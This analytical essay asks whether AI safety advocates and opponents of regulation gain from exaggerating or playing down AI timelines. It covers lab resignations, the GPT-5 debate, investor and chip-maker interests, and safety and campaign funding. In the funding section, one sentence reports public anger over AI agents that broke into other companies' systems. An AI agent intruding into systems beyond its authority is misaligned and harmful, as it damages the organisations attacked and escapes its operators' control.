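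Other surveys also leave unclear how views of AI's danger relate to expectations about its pace. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In their own survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the question didn't say by when. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Many people who expect AGI evidently don't use that forecast to argue for caution.

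### Giving up equity

Some employees have put their own money at risk to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, a decision that Alexander says "could have cost him $2 million in equity". He probably kept the equity. After journalists revealed these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back equity that employees had already earned and never would. But Kokotajlo refused before Altman said this, when he had good reason to expect the loss, so his refusal is still strong evidence that his warnings were sincere.

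Jacob Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic, according to Alexander, though the amount would depend on how much of his equity he had already earned. In his resignation thread, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If they were deliberately exaggerating the danger, they would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, and outsiders can't check these conversations, but he was well placed to hear them during his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

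His warning includes a date, so it is partly a claim about pace. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, recently gave a warning that is also partly about pace. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

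Someone who expects fast progress should also expect shares in AI companies to rise, so by their own estimate they lose more by giving up such shares than a sceptic would. But money is worth less to someone who thinks everybody may be dead by 2030. Either way, the sacrifice is hard to explain unless the person believes the forecast.

Quitting an AI company to warn about the dangers of AI is evidence against dishonesty, but it is poor evidence that the person's forecast is right or that colleagues share it. Alexander says that dozens of people have done so. These companies employ thousands of people, and those who leave in protest are likely to be the most alarmed. Some then join or found safety organisations, as Kokotajlo did with the AI Futures Project, and this selection effect fills the field with people who have short timelines.

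### The cost of being wrong about dates

Advocates who cared only about their reputations would probably keep their dates vague or distant, because nobody can refute a warning that AI may someday cause a catastrophe. A forecast of catastrophe in 2027 will be publicly wrong if that year ends without one.

Some safety advocates worry about using up credibility too early. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks that pushing for a pause in AI development too soon might spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving very quickly and a pause would matter most. A reader raised this argument in the comments on *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), a post by Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US. Elmore replied that trying to choose the perfect moment is too clever, and that her campaign gains influence with time and conversation.

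Another reader defended her with Evan Hubinger's 2022 argument that influence seems to grow with use, since presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to pass more. This answers only part of Shulman's objection, because the presidents in the example had succeeded. A campaign that secured a pause might well become more influential, but it is hard to see how a campaign would gain influence if the catastrophe it predicted didn't happen when expected.

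The threat of embarrassment restrains a movement more than it restrains any one organisation in it. An organisation that publishes an early date for AGI gets most of the attention, but if the date passes quietly, the public may blame safety advocates in general. If ten organisations shared the blame equally, each would bear only a tenth of the blame for its own false alarm. Careful forecasters face embarrassment too. When a forecaster correctly gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain year, that year will pass without AGI four times out of five, and many people will remember each of those forecasts as a failed prediction.

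Safety advocates also have reasons to hope for a plateau. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that an AI takeover is probably less likely if advanced AI takes longer to arrive. Researchers would have more time to work, governments would have more warning, and progress would probably be slower even after AI had automated AI research. Wishful thinking would therefore lead advocates to predict a plateau.

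Safety advocates who have spent a decade preparing for AGI may want their work to prove necessary. Some may also have a financial interest in continued progress. Forethought expects that if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, the AI safety community's investments in AI companies will make it "fairly rich", though with little time to spend the money well. Advocates with such investments would lose money from a plateau even though it would help their cause.

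Publicizing short timelines can even work against safety advocates' goals. One commenter on Elmore's post had trouble understanding why advocates try to persuade the general public of them. An investor who accepts the forecast but not the warning has good reason to invest more in AI companies, which would speed up the progress that advocates fear.

The best evidence that safety advocates sincerely expect rapid AI progress comes from how they plan their own lives. Elmore describes people who abandon promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, and people who come to PauseAI for career advice and say that a PhD is obviously ruled out. She thinks they are making a mistake. But people who turn down years of training because of a forecast plainly believe it, and their own careers suffer if it is wrong.

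### Caution without dates

Elmore herself thinks safety advocates talk too much about timelines. She wrote in April 2025 that the risk of catastrophe had been "too high and too close" for at least two years, and that this was enough to justify an indefinite pause on building more advanced models. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. One reader agreed, saying that mass unemployment or a threat to human survival would require the same policies whether it was five years away or seven.

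If she is right, advocates have less to gain from early dates than their critics suppose, because they can make their case without such dates. Her argument still assumes a rough timeline in which the danger is close. A difference of two years may not matter to a legislator, but a difference of 30 would, and a real scaling wall could delay the danger that long.

Several commenters replied that dates also matter for practical decisions, because they affect which US administration will make the most important choices about AI, when donors should spend their money, and whether a young person has time for graduate school. One added that research on timelines had already been "very useful" in drawing attention to AGI and its risks, including within governments. Elmore accepts that a good forecast can be a tool for outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example. These concessions deserve some weight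 because they come from people who want more caution about AI. Advocates don't need early dates, but some know from experience that such dates get attention.

### Planning for an unlikely date

An organisation may also focus on short timelines that it considers unlikely, because it expects its work to matter most if they come true. If AGI arrives in three years, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person working on the problem may make a large difference. If it arrives much later, governments and thousands of new researchers will probably be working on the problem too. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the difference someone's work would make in a given scenario. To decide where to put its effort, an organisation has to multiply its leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability.

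Suppose an organisation gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years. Preparing for early AGI would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if AGI came that soon, and preparing for later AGI would lower it by 0.2 points if AGI came later. The expected reductions are 0.20 and 0.16 points, so the organisation should plan for the early date even though it thinks a later one is four times as likely. An outsider who read only its publications might conclude that it was confident of AGI within three years.

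The result changes easily, as these invented numbers show:

| Assumptions | Value of preparing for early AGI | Value of preparing for later AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of early AGI | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 10% chance of early AGI | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 20% chance, but preventing a later catastrophe is worth 1.4 times as much | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.2 × 1.4 ≈ 0.22 |

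The last row reflects how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover, which Forethought thinks people have neglected. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and estimates that the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A very fast transition could leave a handful of people in control of most of the world's resources. Forethought rates the 2045 scenario worst, mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

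By this estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by as much as 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier date to offer more leverage. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't put tens of billions of dollars to good use in a year or two. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled coups, leverage is probably highest if AGI is more than ten years away. Forethought describes the work as rough and is not very confident in its conclusions.

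If this is right, a donor who understood the leverage argument would be less inclined than a researcher to focus on very short timelines. That somewhat weakens the claim that organisations must predict AGI within a couple of years to please their funders, at least where the funders reason this way.

The leverage argument can justify an organisation's choice of projects but not its forecasts. If a group says that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, the usefulness of its work in that scenario has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Groups that plan for early AGI while thinking it unlikely can avoid misleading people by publishing their probability estimate alongside the plan.

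## The case that opponents of regulation gain from saying AI progress is slow

Safety advocates make a matching accusation against opponents of regulation. New AI rules would soon cost companies and their investors money, so both gain if legislators think the danger is remote. A forecast of slow progress also lets them oppose regulation without finding fault with each bill. Much of the evidence comes from August 2025.

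### The argument over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks wrote that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, pull ahead of its rivals and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said that the top models were instead getting similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics. He also called predictions of apocalyptic job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

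Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could well kill everyone, replied in *GPT-5*, a thezvi essay about the launch. He wrote that Washington was rapidly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and AGI was no longer a worry, and that this was "super convenient" for officials who treated AI as a race for market share. Transformer made a milder complaint, that the launch might leave people like Sacks with "a false sense of security". Transformer was not accusing them of dishonesty, since people with a false sense of security believe what they are saying.

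The idea that GPT-5 had failed spread quickly. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, quotes the safety advocate Dave Kasten as saying that people in Washington who barely used AI kept asking him what would happen now. The Financial Times wrote that "with AGI no longer considered a risk", the government had turned to spreading American chips and models around the world.

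Lovely also points out that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had announced in July that it expected to resume those sales. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* notes that the White House had also published its plan for speeding up AI development on 23 July. These decisions came before GPT-5's launch, so the launch cannot have caused them. Mowshowitz himself says this, and calls the launch only "the latest talking point" for people who had already decided what to do.

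The remaining accusation is that officials who already wanted light regulation engaged in motivated reasoning and too quickly accepted evidence that suited them. The order of events fits that accusation, but it also fits an honest official who had long doubted that AGI was close and saw GPT-5 as confirmation.

Sacks and Krishnan had some grounds for doubt. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Altman gains from forecasts of fast progress, so his retreat was notable. But he also said that month that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

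### A wall is different from the absence of a takeoff

Sacks was denying a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise sharply within months or a few years. He did not say that AI progress had stalled, and in the same post he reported "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and said people should celebrate it as great engineering. Cowen agreed with him and was also "quite pleased with GPT-5".

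The computer scientist Cal Newport came much closer to claiming that AI progress has stalled. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which discusses his New Yorker article on GPT-5, he asked whether today's AI is "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". The answer is no if the next few models are much better, whereas someone who only denies a takeoff can accept years of rapid improvement without changing their mind.

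A legislator who reads that AGI is overhyped and that the doomers were wrong may well conclude that AI progress is slowing, even though Sacks reported strong improvement. Opponents of regulation can benefit from this misreading without saying anything false.

Sacks's evidence against a takeoff was also weak, because few people had expected one by August 2025. In *AI 2027*, for example, the fictional company doesn't automate programming until early 2027. Suppose someone gave a takeoff before 2030 a 30% chance, and thought a close race between companies in 2025 was 80% likely if a takeoff was coming and 90% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the close race should lower their estimate of a takeoff only to about 28%. Sacks was right that companies couldn't keep leapfrogging each other if one of them had already taken off, but the leapfrogging shows only that none had taken off yet.

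A close race is better evidence about who will control advanced AI than about how capable it will become, because several companies could all speed up together. Sacks cares a lot about control, since he thinks the most likely dystopia is an alliance of corporate and state power that censors people. This gives him a sincere reason to welcome competition, apart from any investment. He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", while Krishnan's statement had no such caveat.

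### From slow progress to no regulation

Safety advocates say their opponents argue that GPT-5 was a small advance, so AI progress is slowing, so AGI is a long way off, so governments don't need to regulate advanced AI yet. Each step is weaker than it looks. Few opponents have made the argument in full, and Sacks's post doesn't discuss any particular law.

GPT-5 was a small advance only compared with models released a few months earlier. Obsolete compares it with GPT-4, which is the fairer comparison for a full new version. On a test of real software problems, a late 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. The time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, rose from about five minutes to over two hours. Users never experienced the improvement all at once because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

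Even if GPT-5 had been a small advance, it was one product from one company. Altman said that OpenAI could have built another giant model but was short of chips, so it made one that was cheap to run. Transformer reported that another OpenAI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics around the same time.

A slowdown also doesn't mean that AGI is far away. Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, estimated in 2025 that AGI was perhaps 8 to 15 years off. Krishnan's conclusion depends heavily on what he meant by "imminent". GPT-5 was decent evidence that OpenAI would not have AGI within six months or a year, but it provided very little evidence about the next ten years.

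People who expect AGI later do have less reason to rush regulation. Suppose GPT-5 had halved someone's estimate of the chance of AGI within five years, from 20% to 10%. The expected benefit of preparing for it would halve too. A policy whose expected benefit had been six times its cost would still be worth three times its cost, but one that had barely paid for itself would no longer be worthwhile. A slowdown can therefore justify postponing expensive rules for systems that don't exist yet, but it is a poor reason to postpone cheap ones, such as requiring companies to report test results. Those reports would also help governments find out whether progress was slowing.

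Some dangers don't depend on AGI. When OpenAI published the weights of a model in August 2025, letting anyone download and modify it, the company concluded that the model might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. *Obsolete* counters that a series of marginal increases could end with a model that guides someone through starting a pandemic, and companies can't take back weights once people have copied them. Slow progress would help prevent this only if governments used the extra time.

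### What investors and chip makers gain

Opponents of regulation have different interests, and several of them would lose money if people believed in a wall. What each group gains depends on which forecast the public accepts:

| Group | If people expect a wall | If people expect steady gains | If people expect a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Customers cut their orders | Customers keep ordering, and exports look like ordinary trade | Customers may order more, but governments may restrict exports |
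| Investors in AI start-ups | Start-ups lose value | Start-ups can build on better and cheaper models | One model company may take most of the profit, or governments may intervene |
| Researchers with a rival method | Funders look for alternatives | Funders see less need for an alternative | Funders see almost no need for one |
| Present-harm critics | The industry looks dishonest, but AI may lose the public's interest | Attention goes to AI that people already use | Attention goes to extinction |

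Sacks said he had sold his AI and crypto investments before joining the White House, but SFist (2025) reports that The New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments he had kept. His disclosures list many of these companies as hardware or software firms, although they market themselves as AI companies. According to Gizmodo, the Times also found that some of his holdings had benefited, or stood to benefit, from policies he recommended. A spokesperson denied any conflict of interest.

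Sacks had ethics waivers for his government work. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of legal ethics, told Michigan Public (2025) that they were a "sham" meant to let him profit from his position. But *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI, two of the companies building the most advanced models.

An investor like Sacks, with hundreds of stakes in smaller technology companies, would lose if AI progress stalled, because those companies' products would stop improving. He could also lose from a takeoff, because a superintelligent model might replace the products. He would gain most if several model companies kept competing on quality and price. His post forecast almost exactly this outcome, though he may be correct. He predicted that many specialised applications would share the profits and called this "great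 news for the startup ecosystem".

Chip makers have a similar interest in steady progress, and a particular reason to deny that a takeoff is near. Selling advanced chips to a rival looks reckless if the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, but if AI is an ordinary market, the US government may prefer to have its rival's companies depend on American chips. In August 2025, Transformer quoted Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, as believing in AGI but not "in the idea that AI will be smarter than people". That month Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export some chips to China in return for 15% of the sales.

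One reader of Mowshowitz's essay accused capitalists of saying that AGI is near when they want to invest in software and far away when they want to sell hardware. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, doesn't fit this theory. He said in early 2026 that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create "god AI", according to TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, and urged the industry to focus on incremental improvements. But in September he said that OpenAI's newest model had achieved AGI and mentioned how many Nvidia chips were used to train it.

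Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations of AGI by Huang. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a much less demanding standard than a godlike machine. A customer who believes both of his claims has good reason to buy chips and little reason to fear them. Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly does, as Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, but its shares fell 2% the next trading day, so the declaration doesn't seem to have impressed investors.

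Huang also complains that warnings of doom discourage investment in AI, including in work that could make it safer, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*. If he is right, that is evidence against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to raise money. Slashdot reports that he has accused companies that ask governments for more regulation of being "deeply conflicted", but a chip maker who asks for less regulation also has a conflict of interest.

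Some investors have claimed a plateau despite these interests. In November 2024 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said that six models were "hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", according to Benzinga's *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders*. His partner Ben Horowitz said of the extra computing power, "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all", according to Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*. Both remarks came amid the first reports of a plateau.

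A ceiling on AI progress would help start-ups catch up with the leading model companies, but it would also make the whole industry less valuable, so it is hard to see what the two men gained by announcing one. Venture capitalists may care less about any single forecast than their critics suppose. a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026) describes venture portfolios as designed to back conflicting outcomes at once. In October 2025 the firm's podcast also hosted the AI commentator Nathan Labenz, who questioned the slowdown story (Labenz and Torenberg, *Is AI Slowing Down?*, 2025). These investors have a much clearer interest in light regulation, and some fund political campaigns to get it.

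### Fast progress without the danger

By 2026 several prominent opponents of regulation no longer relied on the claim that AI progress was slow. Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier and that the public vastly underestimated its pace, according to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. In the same interview he dismissed fears of mass unemployment. In June he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress were regulation, policy and infrastructure rather than technology, according to the summary of Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*.

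Andreessen's case against AI doom has never depended much on the pace of progress. He argued in 2023 that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster (Fortune, 2023). Since then he has gone from seeing a ceiling on capabilities to announcing AGI, and he has opposed strict regulation throughout. A critic might say that he starts from the conclusion and picks whatever argument suits the moment. Andreessen could answer that his main premise has stayed the same. Testing that premise would require studying how AI systems behave, and forecasts of their progress would help little.

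Sacks changed his emphasis too. At Davos in January 2026, he warned that 1,200 state AI laws and a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race with China (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He left his White House post in March, and in May he wrote that stopping AI progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). He attributed 75% of first-quarter economic growth to AI. This argument works only if AI keeps attracting enormous investment, which would be hard to sustain if people believed AI progress was stalling.

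After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But he didn't answer the calls for a slowdown by saying that progress was already slow. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down on their own, and that he wanted product liability rather than government approval to discipline AI companies.

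Liability gives a company a reason to be careful if the company can afford to pay for the harm it might cause. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction. So Sacks's preference for liability makes sense if the worst plausible accident is fairly small. The faster AI improves, the more his argument depends on evidence that AI isn't dangerous.

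### Rival researchers and present-harm critics

Yann LeCun has more to gain than any investor if scaling stops improving language models. He shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and he has argued for years that scaling language models will not produce human-level intelligence. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that develops world models, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Investors who think language models will soon do everything have little reason to fund an alternative.

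But LeCun held this view long before he had a company to promote. He published a plan for a different kind of AI in 2022, while working for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. His scepticism about those models did not suit his employer, so he probably didn't adopt it for money. Now that his company depends on it, he may find it harder to abandon, just as Dario Amodei may find it harder to stop fearing AI. LeCun also expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route, so legislators can't conclude that all AI progress will be slow, even if he is right about language models.

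Critics who focus on AI's present harms compete more directly with safety advocates for attention and funding. Journalists have limited space, foundations have limited budgets, and a hearing about extinction leaves less time for one about biased hiring software. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complains that the promise of AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about how AI affects society. If people stopped expecting AGI soon, the issues the institute studies would probably get more attention.

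Some critics also earn money from scepticism through books, talks and newsletters. A writer who has told subscribers for years that AI is overhyped may lose some of them by saying otherwise. This is a good reason to check such a writer's predictions, but the incentive has little to do with opposing regulation, and most present-harm critics want more regulation.

Academics can reply that a tenured professor earns the same salary whether or not AI progress slows. Criticizing AI can also hurt researchers' careers, because they often rely on AI companies for funding, computing power, access to models and jobs for their students. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

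The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University offer the most developed case for gradual change. They published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, before GPT-5's launch could have influenced it. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, and they don't claim that AI has stopped improving. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They favour policies that make society more resilient over drastic limits on who may have powerful models.

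They too have something to lose if they are wrong, because they named their newsletter after the essay. But readers can check their evidence against data on how businesses and hospitals use AI. Andreessen makes a similar argument. In April 2026 he said that the messy reality of eight billion people would make change slower than either utopians or doomers expect, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He profits if governments accept this argument and leave the industry alone, so it is more persuasive coming from the two academics.

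Safety advocates object that AI companies could use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that researchers still have to learn from real-world use, which takes time however capable the models are. The two sides therefore disagree about how much AI can speed up research inside a company before that research needs results from real-world use.

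## Who pays each side, and whether the money depends on fast progress

The best-known totals for AI safety funding come from people who object to it, and they combine money already given with money that donors may give one day. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Commitments often cover several years, so grantees will spend much of this money later.

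### What the critics' totals count

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose earlier estimate David Sacks had used, put the total at $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $2.034 billion of that, or 71%. The size is believable, since Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 to 2026 come to about $1.5 billion and it has funded this work for around a decade. But Weiss-Blatt adds projected grants to past ones, so funders have not yet spent the full amount. A single sum for many years also can't show whether grants rose when forecasters began to expect AGI sooner.

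Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of the field vary a lot. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding, based on about $336 million since 2017. Coefficient Giving committed more than that in 2025 alone, so that estimate is probably too low now.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative campaign group Bull Moose Project, gives much larger numbers. According to the report, donors from effective altruism and people connected with Anthropic have "already deployed" $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. Of the $5.9 billion, $3.9 billion consists of grants from Coefficient Giving, apparently for every cause it supports, including malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI safety received at most about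 a third of that, even though Coefficient Giving's funding for it doubled that year.

The group counts $611 million in political donations from the network it describes, which includes the Democratic donors Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Such donors have many reasons to give to Democrats, and AI may not be the main one. The group's president, Buzzetti, then inflated the claim in a press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, writing that the network had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", about ten times the political giving the group had counted.

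The $37.8 billion is an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders might give away. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives the same figure and shows the arithmetic. Forbes had estimated that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, and the founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, which comes to roughly $5.4 billion each. The pledges name no recipients, and much of the money may go to global health, so the Bull Moose Project is wrong to describe the $37.8 billion as committed to a political machine.

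The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* also objects to the report's origins. It points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. It also criticises the New York Post for quoting the head of Build American AI in its coverage of the report without saying who funds that group. These ties are a good reason to check the report's numbers, though they would not matter much if the numbers had proved correct.

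### What the other side spends

Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, the largest campaign network against strict AI regulation. The network wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

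Some of this money is hard to trace. *The Proxy Battle* says that Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. By Hashim and Irwin's count, it had spent $28.4 million on the elections by mid-October 2026, and it finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the rest was probably pledged but never paid, and Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

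Safety advocates have campaign money too. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has received $20 million from Anthropic and $1 million from Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to the Public First network and barred its use on elections. The restriction may have little effect, because funding the network's other work can free up money for campaigns.

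The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran for Congress. Stan reports that Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. He lost the primary to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

According to a tracker that Stan cites, AI campaign funds on both sides spent $79 million on House and Senate races. That total excludes state elections, for which Meta set up its own campaign funds in 2025 and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars. A full count would also include Innovation Council Action. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) names it, along with Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz, among the main promoters of attacks on safety groups.

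Only a few of these sums can be compared:

| Sum | What it covers | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments in 2026 | Its commitments in earlier years |
| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt's total of past and projected grants | None of the other sums |
| $5.9 billion | The Bull Moose Project's total for many causes and for politics | None of the other sums |
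| $37.8 billion | What Anthropic's founders might give away at a $380 billion valuation | The same estimate at another valuation |
| $15 million and $8.1 million | Public First's and Leading the Future's spending on Bores's primary | Each other |
| $79 million | Both sides' spending on House and Senate seats | Other industries' spending in the same elections |

The two sides' campaign funds are the closest match for comparison, and they are similar in size. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is about 35 times Leading the Future's $28.4 million, but most of the $1 billion pays for research and training rather than political advertising. The safety advocates' opponents also fund their own research and publicity largely from company budgets, which companies don't have to publish by cause.

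Very little of the opponents' money pays for forecasts of slow progress. Leading the Future's donors want a particular kind of law, and Build American AI's main theme is that China may overtake the United States, which would hardly matter if AI had stalled. The network also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Its donations dried up in the third quarter of 2026, when AI was improving quickly, and Hashim and Irwin attribute this to its partisan moves, a revolt by OpenAI's staff and public anger over AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. Transformer, which published their article, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which is a reason for some caution about its verdict on a rival network. The article's information about donations and withdrawals comes from public filings and named news outlets.

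### How AI company shares become safety grants

The fortunes that fund AI safety depend much more directly on fast progress, because some consist of shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Safety donors had ties to AI companies before that. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount how Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

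In an online discussion, Tallinn described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He conceded that critics were fair to ask why he would invest in a technology he fears. He argued that leading AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly.

Effective altruists use the term "mission hedging" for investing so that a donor has more money when the problem they want to solve is more urgent. Suppose a donor puts $100 million into AI shares, which will grow tenfold if progress is fast and lose 80% of their value if it stalls. The donor will have $1 billion to spend if the danger is close and $20 million if it is remote. An ordinary investment that grew by half in both cases would provide $150 million, which is too little if the danger is close and more than necessary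 if it is remote. The hedge is sensible for the donor, but it also means that the organisations receiving the grants have a budget 50 times larger if progress is fast than if it stalls.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, however, and Tallinn said that this limits his giving and that his policy "does not work too well" if timelines are very short. Anthropic went public five and a half years after he invested, so a catastrophe in 2025 would have come before he could spend most of the gain. A donor with such shares does best if AI improves quickly for years and becomes dangerous only after the donor has sold.

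Anthropic went public in November 2026. Investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), up from $380 billion in February and, according to Fortune (2026), $965 billion by June. Under Transformer's assumptions, the founders' pledges amount to about a tenth of the company. Their value would have grown from about $38 billion in February to $97 billion in June and $175 billion in November, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

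Moskovitz's holding is harder to estimate. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, put it at between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic, or $3 billion to $9 billion, when the company was worth $350 billion. At five times that valuation, the range would be $14 billion to $44 billion before dilution. Transformer's comparisons imply that his estimated wealth was around $10 billion in early 2026. If these estimates are roughly accurate, Anthropic may now account for most of the fortune behind the largest AI safety funder. According to the wiki, he also moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. This would stop him from profiting personally from those shares, but the charities that expect the money would still gain when Anthropic's value rose.

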